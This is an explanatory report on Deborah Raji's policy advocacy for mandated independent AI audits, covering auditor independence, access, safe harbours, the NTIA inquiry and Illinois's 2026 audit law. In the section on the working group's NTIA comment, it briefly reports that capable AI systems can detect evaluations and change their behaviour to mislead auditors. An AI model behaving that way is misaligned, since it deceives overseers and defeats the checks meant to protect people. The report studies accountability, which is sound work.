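# Deborah Raji's policy advocacy for mandated AI audits and accountability rules

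## Deborah Raji and her case against leaving audits to companies

Inioluwa Deborah Raji is a computer scientist who studies how to test software that scores, sorts or recognises people and is used in decisions about them. For several years she has urged US policymakers not to leave that testing to the companies that build the software. She wants independent auditors to have legal standing, access to the systems they examine, and protection from lawsuits.

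Her policy work repeatedly involves three federal bodies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advises on communications and internet policy but cannot impose binding rules on AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law.

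Raji came to the subject in 2017 as an intern at the machine-learning company Clarifai. She was helping to train a model to filter out explicit images, and noticed that it kept flagging harmless pictures of people of colour. The pornographic images in the training data showed a more diverse set of people than the stock photographs used as examples of safe content. She told TIME for a 2023 profile, *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*, that when she asked for more diverse data, the answer was that it was hard enough to get any data at all.

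Since then, Raji has worked both inside and outside companies. According to her CV, she worked at Google with its Ethical AI team from June 2018 to November 2019 and was lead author of a 2020 paper that sets out a framework for companies to audit themselves. She then spent a year as a fellow of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that exposes bias in AI products. She held a fellowship from 2021 at the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with the health of the internet, and led a small team there on open-source audit tools from 2022 to 2025. She also began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021. According to Stanford RegLab's *Deb Raji* page, she is now a visiting fellow at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, and will join it as a center fellow and assistant professor of computer science in fall 2027.

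Raji's work on facial recognition shows why she distrusts a company's own test results. Sellers of these systems did audit them, according to her profile on Innovators Under 35, an awards site. But their test photographs had the same demographic imbalance as their training photographs, so a system could score over 95% in an honest audit and only 60% for minority groups once in use. Raji helped Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League compile a test set with an even spread of skin colour and gender, and run the audits.

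### What counts as an audit

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Xu and colleagues, defines an audit as an evaluation of how a system performs against expected behaviour, carried out as part of a broader process of accountability. Under this definition, a performance test that doesn't oblige anyone to act afterwards is a measurement rather than an audit.

HireVue's software helps employers assess job applicants. Suppose its scores are expected not to favour men over equally qualified women. If HireVue's own staff check this, they conduct a first-party audit. If an employer that licenses the software checks it, or pays someone to check that the software meets the terms of the contract, that is a second-party audit. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body checks the software, usually against standards fixed in advance.

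Raji and her co-authors also divide each of these types into internal and external oversight. Internal oversight comes from people with an employment or contractual tie to the company, and external oversight from people with neither. External examiners of HireVue might have no access to its software, and they might care about something no contract mentions, such as whether the scores predict job performance.

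HireVue hired ORCAA, a consulting firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its product. Many people would call this a third-party audit because ORCAA is a separate firm, but the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, classes contracted audit vendors, including PwC and Deloitte, as second-party auditors. Raji and colleagues observe that such an audit may not count as external oversight either, since the company pays for it. They care less about the label than about who picks the auditor, who pays, and who decides what the public gets to read. They cite conflicted reporting of ORCAA's findings as evidence that a company can manipulate even a consultant's work when it controls publication.

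### Five weaknesses in the audit landscape

*Outsider Oversight*, which Raji wrote with three Stanford co-authors, sets out five faults in US audit policy as it stood in 2022. The first is that policymakers had focused on prescribing what an audit must contain, and had mostly assumed that the company would carry it out. New York City's rule for hiring tools specified the details of a "bias" audit. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in Congress, listed the minimum contents of an algorithmic impact assessment, a broader review of a system's likely effects that is usually done by the organisation behind the system. Britain's data protection regulator even described the types of graphs and calculations it expected. Such checks suit people who already have access to the system and the company's cooperation.

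Later experience in New York supports this concern. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for forensic DNA software, cites recent research which found that an audit might meet the requirements of the city's hiring law without fully assessing bias. Such an audit can do harm by giving a product unearned credibility.

A second fault is that company auditors tend to focus on what matters to the company. They work from legal requirements and the company's own principles, which direct them to the concerns of regulators and customers. Raji and colleagues write that a maker of policing software will attend to what police officers need, though the people being policed may want something else. Auditors also favour what is easy to measure. Critics have accused HireVue, Twitter and Facebook of promoting a narrow focus on fairness that drew attention away from privacy, misinformation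 and whether the product was valid. An invalid hiring tool could treat men and women identically and still reject applicants at random.

Raji told Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that companies usually run their internal reviews before release, so the reviews can miss what happens in use. She said companies also rarely publish the reviews, so outsiders cannot learn from them. Companies, she said, "have not been reliable sources of information about the effectiveness of their own systems".

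The third fault is conflict of interest, which the paper illustrates with Google and Facebook. Google dismissed researchers on an internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved critical to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed warnings from its own researchers about bias and misinformation campaigns. These cases concern research more than audits in the strict sense. They show what a company can do with an inconvenient finding, but not how often companies do it. The public record may be a poor guide to that, because failures make the news and successes often go unseen. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that most AI audits are internal, and that a thorough one before release often leads the company to fix the fault before anyone outside hears of it.

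The fourth fault is that when lawmakers did provide for outsiders, they admitted few of them. The European Union's Digital Services Act allowed external access only to academic researchers. US bills relied on the FTC for enforcement, and other proposals would have made regulators the main external auditors, though they lacked the staff to do the job. The 2022 Algorithmic Accountability Act called for 75 new positions at the FTC.

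The fifth is a record of audits that failed because capacity was so limited. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, regularly tests commercial face recognition software. It did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after the Algorithmic Justice League's Gender Shades audit had exposed the problem in commercial products. For years it therefore missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji lists NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects among the government documents that cite her work. The Food and Drug Administration largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when it assessed medical devices that use AI.

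The NIST case supports Raji's call for many kinds of auditor better than it supports handing audits to a single public agency. NIST sold no face recognition software and had every reason to test it properly, but its test fell short because nobody running it had broken the results down by group. It took people with different concerns to show that this was worth doing.

Raji objects to a policy that relies only on company employees and hired consultants, not to internal audits themselves. She helped design a method for internal audits, and *Outsider Oversight* credits such audits with aligning people inside a company. Internal staff can also examine a system before its release, which *Can AI be Auditable?* judges far more effective than repairing it afterward.

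### The 2023 voluntary commitments and the Senate forum

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included testing the security of their systems before release, sharing information about managing risks and investing in cybersecurity, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, the Associated Press reported in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). Eight more companies joined on September 12.

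Voluntary third-party oversight still falls short of what Raji was asking for, since a company that volunteers for scrutiny can also choose who carries it out. She told TIME that year that without regulation, developers are left to report on their own products, and nothing obliges them to tell users honestly how well a system will work. She was describing the industry in general, not the July promises, but those promises did not change what the law required of developers.

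Mozilla, whose foundation supported Raji's research, criticised self-regulation. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Linda Griffin, Mozilla's vice president for public policy, compared the moment to the early days of the internet and of social media, when big companies had also assured lawmakers that they knew what was right (Griffin, 2023). The article gives Mozilla's view, not Raji's.

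The White House AI commitments had a better defence than their critics allowed. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) granted that it was easy to call them weak, vague and late. But a public promise gives the FTC something to enforce, because a company that breaks it may have deceived its customers. Breaches are hard to detect, however. When Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they had to rely on the companies' public disclosures. Such a score can reward a company for describing its safety tests, but it cannot establish that the tests were any good.

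On September 13, the day after the second group of companies signed up, Raji took part in the first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of private meetings that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened to prepare for legislation. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 22 guests, including Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and more than 65 senators, who could listen but not ask questions. Around 60% of the guests were public figures from well-known tech companies. The organisers kept the press out, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent".

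The public knows about the discussion from official statements, participants' remarks and leaks. Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should regulate AI, but they agreed on little else. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to build on bodies such as NIST. In her interview with TIME that year, Raji focused on systems already in use. She warned of wrongful arrests after mistaken identifications and of housing discrimination, and described many deployments as "pretty haphazardly executed".

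At the fourth forum, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised the subject of hiring with the senators again. He told Miller that some kinds of AI do not appear to work for anyone, and he urged scepticism about software that analyses video of job candidates. He asked for mandatory transparency about whether such products work, which a bias audit would not reveal.

### The case for voluntary accountability

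The fullest opposing argument came from Chilson and Rinehart (2023), two fellows at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, they told the agency that software had been accountable for decades, chiefly to its customers. They argued that a company with a bad product loses business to its rivals, its reputation suffers as reviews spread, and buyers refuse to pay its price, and that general laws reinforce these market pressures. They saw a place for audits and certifications when companies adopt them to win trust, and said new firms were already forming to sell them.

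Chilson and Rinehart admit two exceptions. Buyers may know too little to judge a technical product, and a product may harm people who didn't buy it and whose complaints therefore don't reduce the seller's sales.

HireVue sells its hiring software to employers. If the software recommends poor workers, the employer will eventually notice and may switch to a competitor. But if it turns away good applicants, the employer never meets them, and the applicants have no contract to cancel and often don't know what went wrong. Market pressure therefore does the least to protect rejected applicants, whose concerns Raji says internal audits overlook.

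That does not settle the matter in her favour, because Chilson and Rinehart hold that the government must show not only a market failure but also that its remedy works and is worth the cost. They cite experiments in which simpler privacy notices barely changed what people understood or how much they shared. They also fear that mandates would burden small firms more than large ones and encourage a "box-checking" mentality, in which companies put effort into compliance instead of better products. New York's hiring law partly supports this last concern.

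Yet Raji and her co-authors had raised much the same concern a year earlier. They compared AI audits to the ratings that investors use to judge companies on environmental and social conduct, where vague standards let certificates become "cheap talk". Companies can also exploit good audits. Clearview AI, a face recognition firm, advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing legal action over how it had gathered its photographs. Chilson and Rinehart would still leave audits mostly to market demand, whereas Raji would change the rules on who conducts them, how independent auditors must be, what access they get, and what must happen after an audit.

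Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation focused mainly on cost in responding to the NTIA's 2024 report, which called for independent audits. Omaar argued in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that the country should encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster. The point about adaptation has some merit, since Raji concedes that algorithmic auditing has no professional code of conduct and no settled standard for a thorough audit. She replies that the people these systems already harm cannot wait for the field to mature.

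Voluntary openness has sometimes produced results. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped pictures for previews often favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter released the code and ran a contest inviting outsiders to look for biases in it. *Can AI be Auditable?* presents this response as an example of auditing done right, but Twitter was free to ignore the users who spotted the problem. Raji told Stanford HAI that other companies have responded to outside testers with civil suits or charges under anti-hacking laws.

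## How her proposed system of third-party audits would work

Raji presented an alternative at a Stanford conference in November 2021. A national incident reporting system would gather complaints about algorithms and help decide which algorithms to audit first. An audit oversight board would certify auditors, set their standards and oversee their work. Companies would have to give certified auditors access to data, which a regulator would arrange. According to Stanford HAI, she thought the FTC could run the scheme because it already had wide access to company information, an incident database and a process for vetting outside auditors. *Outsider Oversight*, published in 2022, describes the design in more detail and compares it with audits in fields such as finance, medicine and pollution control.

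### One complaint, from report to result

A hypothetical case shows roughly how the parts fit together, though neither source follows one from start to finish. Suppose a lender's software refuses credit to a business owner because of where she lives. She reports the refusal to the national database. Her complaint proves little by itself, but the regulator finds dozens of others about the same software and makes that software a priority.

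The regulator then invites bids from certified auditors, and a civil rights group wins the work. The oversight board has already checked the group's competence and conflicts of interest. The lender does not choose its auditor, and a central fund pays for the audit. The auditors test only whether the software breaks a particular rule against discrimination in lending. The lender does not have to hand over its code, but it must let them submit invented applications through a controlled interface and see the scores. If two applications differ only in the address and one scores much lower, the auditors have evidence that the software may break the rule.

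The auditors file a full report, a summary goes in a public registry, and the regulator decides whether to act. A later audit checks whether the lender has fixed the fault.

All of this depends on the business owner knowing that software made the decision, and companies rarely disclose that.

### Choosing the target and the question

Complaints have been a useful guide in other fields. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems to city hotlines, so a regulator that only counted complaints could overlook the people with the most problems. The paper therefore recommends adjusting for differences in reporting and seeking out minority views.

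It also recommends that auditors ask precise questions. An auditor might ask whether an advertising platform violates the Fair Housing Act's provisions on disparate treatment, rather than whether it is biased. Without that precision, corporate climate reporting varied widely despite official guidance. Some companies disclosed nothing, others used boilerplate, and a few gave detailed emissions figures. A narrow question can still miss the main problem, as when an audit checks a hiring tool for bias but not for validity. This is another reason to admit many kinds of auditor.

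### Who picks and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditor independence comes from a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. An audit often cost less than the measurements would have, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them.

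The trial covered 473 plants and moved about half of them to a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees in the first year, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

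Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. The old reports had been especially inaccurate for particulates, with auditors reporting 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

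Raji and colleagues slightly overstate this trial's findings when they cite it as evidence for paying auditors from a common pool of government money. The researchers raised the money for the study themselves. They also changed four things at once, so they could not separate the effect of the pool from that of random assignment, re-measurement or accuracy bonuses. They thought the parts depended on each other; for example, without re-measurement, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side.

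The trial also suggests that credentials alone don't ensure honest audits. False reports were common even though Gujarat already recertified its audit teams every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found smaller effects in nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited that supplier before. The average audit found 6.5 violations, so the differences are about 0.6 and 0.3 violations. Nobody re-inspected the factories, so the true number of violations is unknown.

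Raji and her co-authors would let the oversight board decide whether to require companies to change auditors periodically. A new auditor may be less lenient but also knows less about the company, and the evidence on mandatory rotation is mixed. They model the board on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned consulting fees from the company. A similar board for AI could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

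### Access and protection from lawsuits

Every audit system that Raji and her colleagues surveyed gave auditors some access to confidential information. Outside auditors of AI often have none, and the researchers call this "the most significant vulnerability of the current AI audit ecosystem".

The authors point to NIST's face recognition tests, in which companies run their models through a custom interface, as a way to audit a product without asking its maker to publish its code. The maker keeps its trade secrets, and an oversight board can give access only to vetted auditors and only for the question they are investigating. This is a good answer to companies that say confidentiality rules out an audit, but tests through an interface may show that a model treats two groups differently without showing why.

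*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes that government staff carry out safety-critical tests of the most dangerous AI systems, especially tests that require looking inside the model. It bases this proposal on a comparison of nine audit regimes, including those for aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, and estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees. Private auditors would carry out simpler tests under public supervision. Raji's proposal relies more on outsiders, including journalists, law firms and public interest groups.

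Those outsiders currently face legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivered ads. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed watchdog groups. Auditors also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, because collecting public data automatically often breaks a website's terms of service.

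Raji helped measure these problems in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022). The team identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing, interviewed leading practitioners and received 152 survey responses. Half of the third-party auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, while no first-party auditor did. However, only 11 of the 56 respondents who had worked on an audit were third-party auditors. One journalist said the anti-hacking law "constantly hangs as a specter over the work we do". A federal court had ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the law, but the journalist said courts were divided.

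Raji's 2021 proposal called for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who audit in good faith. *Outsider Oversight* links that protection to professional standards, which would set the limited conditions under which an auditor could be liable. An auditor who sold a company's information to a competitor or ignored security rules could lose their credentials. This gives companies some assurance, but if only universities could obtain certification, the journalists and campaigners who exposed many of the known failures would remain unprotected. The authors want certification to be open to them too.

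### Accreditation instead of licensing

Even honest auditors can disagree about the same facts. Daniel Ho, a co-author of *Outsider Oversight*, had tested this with restaurant inspectors in King County, Washington, in a randomised trial reported in *Does Peer Review Work?*. For 16 weeks, half the inspection staff spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, and the two scored violations separately. They disagreed nearly 60% of the time under identical conditions, according to Stanford Law School. The trial used the disagreements to plan training. Consistency improved and inspectors cited more violations, according to a second Stanford Law School account.

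AI auditors lack a shared standard like the health code that restaurant inspectors use. Only 7% of the auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues used a standardised framework and set of tools.

Raji and her colleagues favour training, common standards and accreditation, usually by a professional body, over a government licence. They expect demand for AI auditors to grow quickly, and licensing tends to restrict supply. Its effect on quality is also doubtful. Several studies found that changing the licensing rules for accountants made no meaningful difference, and stricter rules for dentists did not improve patients' results. Raji and her colleagues also think government lacks the staff to inspect everything. Accreditation still leaves room for public oversight, as in accounting.

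Other people in the field were less keen. When asked to rank 13 possible regulations, 75 of the survey's respondents put accreditation last. Some feared it would become a rubber stamp or shut out independent researchers. Most (73%) also preferred separate agencies for different fields to a central body overseeing AI systems. They might still accept a board that oversees only auditors, but Raji proposes more central organisation than many of her colleagues wanted.

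### What happens to the findings

Auditors often have little power once they find a fault. In the same survey, 80% had recommended changes that the company did not make, and 65% lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time.

Raji and colleagues want auditors to file every report in a registry, which would offer summaries either to the public or to people who pass a vetting process, and could give regulators fuller access. A company could no longer hide a bad result behind a confidentiality agreement or edit a report before publication, as it can when it commissions the audit. Repeat audits also matter, because later audits showed that Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminated after the company had said the discrimination would stop.

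The authors prefer summaries to full publication because they want to protect trade secrets and give companies a reason to fix faults. The accounting board similarly keeps certain defects in an audit firm's work private if the firm corrects them within 12 months. Publicity can also distort inspections. A study of restaurant grading in ten jurisdictions found that grades were inflated and inconsistent, and one grading scheme drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

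Outsiders cannot check the work behind a summary. One third-party auditor told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that they give their methods, data and code to the company they've audited, because the company has a strong reason to look for mistakes. Some 82% of survey respondents wanted the law to require disclosure, but 39% would limit it to key metrics and 42% wanted the full code, methods and results.

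### Support for mandates and the objections to them

In the survey, 95% of respondents supported compulsory audits, 53% only for high-stakes systems and 42% for all AI systems. This is stronger evidence of agreement within the field than of mandates working. The researchers had sought out people involved in auditing, some of whom would gain business from a legal requirement.

Cost is a serious objection. Raji and colleagues cite a finding that public companies spent an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal. They acknowledge that broad AI audits could also be expensive, particularly for startups. The figure supports their preference for narrow questions and for choosing targets by risk when money is short, though it is not an estimate of what an AI audit would cost.

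They also admit that very detailed standards encourage box-ticking, and that auditors may stop using their judgement in unusual cases. Vague standards, however, let a company shop around for an auditor who interprets them leniently. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found that 47% of the people they surveyed wanted regulation to define an audit explicitly, while 53% preferred guidelines.

A harder problem is that most of the evidence comes from other industries. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same pollutants at the same outlet and compare the result with a legal limit, but hiring software has no equivalent limit for unfairness or error. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The case for keeping companies from choosing their own auditors is still strong because the conflict of interest is the same, but it is less clear how much more accurate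 this would make AI audits.

*Outsider Oversight* concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. It adds that the features may work only in combination, since access may achieve little if the auditor isn't independent. The paper deliberately leaves open whether the reforms should come through legislation, regulation, enforcement or self-regulation.

### The design applied to New York City and Illinois

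New York City passed a hiring-audit law in 2021 that took effect in 2023. The law is precisely limited to bias in automated hiring tools, but an audit can comply with it and still be incomplete. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA had told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she feared legal definitions of an audit would be too narrow.

Raji and colleagues criticised the city council's proposal for requiring "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" without explaining how to select or vet that auditor. An outsider would also struggle to carry out the prescribed audit without the company's cooperation.

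Illinois addressed more of the design in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It is the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The annual audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models above a set amount of computing power. If an audit cost as much as the Sarbanes-Oxley average, a developer at the revenue threshold would spend less than 0.5% of its revenue on it.

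The audit covers the developer's compliance with rules on managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law would therefore not help the business owner who was refused credit. Among other things, the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published safety framework, including the risk thresholds it set itself. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, but the audits happen yearly, not in response to complaints.

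Independence is the weakest part of the Illinois design. The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, but an auditor may still hope to be rehired next year. The audit provisions do not require random assignment, rotation or independent re-checks. Costanza-Chock and colleagues reserve the term "third-party" for auditors with no contract with the company, so they would call this a second-party audit.

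Access is much better. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking and copying. This access is only for the auditor the developer hires, not for a journalist or campaigner who wants to test the model independently.

The Illinois Act requires auditors to be technically competent and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but its audit provisions do not create an accreditation scheme or oversight board. Raji and colleagues found that auditors needed accreditation in every system they surveyed where companies chose and paid their third-party auditors. Illinois departs from that pattern while standards for AI audits are still unsettled.

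The Illinois law's publication rule goes further than the registry Raji and her co-authors proposed. The developer must publish the audit report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, but it can redact trade secrets and security information. The report must describe any material failures to comply and recommend improvements where needed. The audit provisions do not require the developer to adopt those recommendations. Breaking the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

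The 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half from the law's passage to train enough auditors. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes how traditional audit firms and investors are already shaping the audit market. Under the Illinois rules, developers will be free to choose among the firms that emerge.

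## Her part in the AI Bill of Rights, the Commerce Department inquiry and the 2023 executive order

Before Illinois acted, the Biden administration took up the independent testing of AI in a White House white paper (2022), a Commerce Department inquiry (2023–24) and an executive order (October 2023). None required private companies to admit outside auditors. The white paper cites an article Raji co-wrote. She spoke at the launch of the inquiry, then signed one comment to it and led another. Her CV lists no role in the order, but it includes only selected policy work.

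### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. The principles cover safety and effectiveness, discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of dealing with a person instead. According to its disclaimer, the document is not US government policy, and neither companies nor federal agencies have to comply with it.

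The AI Bill of Rights' provisions on outside scrutiny were close to what Raji and her co-authors asked for that year in *Outsider Oversight*. Under it, developers should build systems that outsiders can test, for example through a software interface. Researchers, journalists, inspectors general and third-party auditors should all get access to the system and to samples of its data. They should have unfiltered access to the version that is ready for use, and nobody should be able to cut them off without "reasonable and verified justification". Without that last condition, a company could end an audit as soon as it turned up something embarrassing.

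One of the white paper's examples is a commercial model that hundreds of hospitals had installed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms.

The Blueprint also asks companies and agencies to report regularly, in plain language, on their data, their error rates for each demographic group and the results of any independent evaluation. To show that a system does not discriminate, they should produce an algorithmic impact assessment that states who carried it out, who evaluated the system and how faults will be corrected. They should publish all this "whenever possible". Where intellectual property, law enforcement or national security prevents that, they should give the information to an oversight body. A company could interpret the intellectual property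 exception very broadly. The Blueprint also leaves out many of the mechanisms in Raji's design, such as the audit oversight board and the safe harbour.

The White House consulted widely for a year before publishing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy lists the speakers at six panels that informed the Blueprint, and Raji is not among them. The Mozilla Foundation, where she was a fellow, co-hosted the series. Speakers at the panel on education, housing and employment called for third-party audits and protections for those audits, so others advocated the idea during the consultation.

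The Blueprint's notes name Raji once, for *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which she wrote with eight others. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. The White House cited model cards as a way to inform the public about automated systems. The citation is therefore to her work on what companies should disclose about themselves, not to her case for outside auditors.

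### The launch of the Commerce Department inquiry

The NTIA inquiry dealt directly with audits, although the agency could only make recommendations. On April 11, 2023, its head, Alan Davidson, announced a request for public comment on policies to support AI audits, assessments and certifications. Pitt Cyber, an institute at the University of Pittsburgh, hosted the announcement. NTIA's *AI Accountability Announcement and Panel Discussion* (2023) lists Raji as a speaker, along with Ben Winters of EPIC, Nat Beuse of the self-driving company Aurora, and Ellen Goodman, an NTIA adviser who became the principal author of the agency's final report.

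At the Pitt panel, Raji defined an audit as an evaluation combined with mechanisms for accountability, according to Rai's article *Biden administration official talks AI accountability procedures at Pitt panel*. *Outsider Oversight* defines an audit in much the same way. Rai presents the evaluation as a check on legal discrimination, but Raji's quoted words cover any expectation people have of a model after its release.

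She also warned that hiring software can be manipulated to pass an anti-discrimination audit while its discriminatory elements stay hidden. This is a problem for laws like New York City's, which prescribe the test in advance. She added that before asking whether products sold as AI are fair, people should ask whether they do what their sellers claim, a question she linked to the FTC.

### What the working group asked for

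On June 12, 2023, Raji and 20 others answered the request with the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)*. The signatories included Daniel Ho, her co-author on *Outsider Oversight*; Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board; Samuel Bowman, a language-model researcher; and Sorelle Friedler, who had helped write the Blueprint. They signed as individuals, not for their employers. The comment gives the group's shared positions, some of which are softer than Raji's own.

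The group wanted the government to "encourage or require" every developer and user of AI applications to evaluate them before and after release. Evaluators would look at what a system can do, including abilities that appear only after further training. They would also check whether it behaves acceptably in the worst cases and how it affects people in a particular setting. The group conceded that existing methods could not yet give credible assurance in many settings. It noted that highly capable systems were increasingly able to detect what a test was for and change their behaviour. Even a fully independent auditor with full access could still get a misleading result from such a system.

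In its firmest request, the group asked the government to mandate technical access for auditors to AI systems in high-stakes areas, and to encourage it elsewhere through tax treatment or government purchasing. Qualified auditors would work through a controlled interface, with deeper access for more sensitive risks. They would also need to interview key staff and request documents.

Many companies forbid audits in their terms of use. The group called these "no audit" clauses a significant barrier and urged the government to scrutinise them and weigh the advantages and disadvantages of banning them.

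The group's safe harbour also differed from the one Raji had proposed in 2021, which protected auditors. It asked the government to consider narrow protection for companies too, provided they fixed the problems an audit found, and cited similar provisions in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This protection would give companies a reason to let auditors in. Depending on how lawmakers drew its limits, it could also make it harder for people to sue over harm an audit had uncovered.

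The group recommended considering audit oversight boards modeled on the accounting board, as *Outsider Oversight* had. It listed a public registry of audit reports as only one option, along with requiring auditors to report to regulators and setting a deadline for companies to respond to recommendations.

The group suggested that government and industry set up a joint fund. It also proposed that a federal agency buying an AI system should hire an independent evaluator at the same time, as a Defense Department contracting scheme allowed. The buyer would then choose the evaluator, which removes the seller's control over the result. The comment does not extend this to private customers or specify who should choose the auditor in other cases. This gap is notable because the evidence from Gujarat is most relevant to how companies and auditors are matched and paid.

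Raji led a separate comment on audit tools from her Mozilla team. Her CV describes the comment as "cited several times" in the agency's final report.

### The accountability chain

The agency published its conclusions in March 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which drew on more than 1,440 comments. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Industry made up 48% of the second group. Nearly half of the individuals were alarmed about AI companies training on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit, so the number of comments is poor evidence of public demand for audits.

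Goodman describes accountability as a chain that runs from information to evaluation to consequences. Suppose an employer wants to use software to screen applicants. The developer first discloses what data it used, how well the software performed and where it fails. The employer can then see whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. An independent evaluator uses the disclosures and access to the system to test the developer's claims. If the claims are false or the risks unacceptable, a regulator can penalise the company, a court can hold it liable or customers can go elsewhere.

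Each stage depends on the others. As Goodman notes, disclosure alone does not hold anyone accountable, because someone must be able to act on it. *Outsider Oversight* goes into much more detail about the auditor's work in the middle of the process.

### How the recommendations compared

Goodman's report contains eight recommendations. Under three of them, agencies would issue guidance on audits, disclosure and liability. Under two others, agencies would support the people, tools and research that evaluation requires. The last three concern independent evaluation, a stronger central capacity in government, and conditions for federal contractors. The table compares the group's main requests with the report's summary of those recommendations.

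| Subject | AI Policy and Governance Working Group | Goodman |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Encourage or require it for all developers and users of AI applications | Require independent evaluation of high-risk AI "as needed" |
| Auditor access | Mandate it for high-stakes systems | Support access tools and "appropriate access", with protections for privacy, security and intellectual property |
| "No audit" clauses | Scrutinise them | No specific proposal |
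| Safe harbour | Consider narrow protection for researchers and companies | No specific proposal |
| Auditor oversight | Consider boards like the one in accounting | Develop certification standards, with government oversight as needed |
| Registry | Possibly a registry of audit reports, open on request | Registries of audits, adverse incidents and high-risk systems in use |
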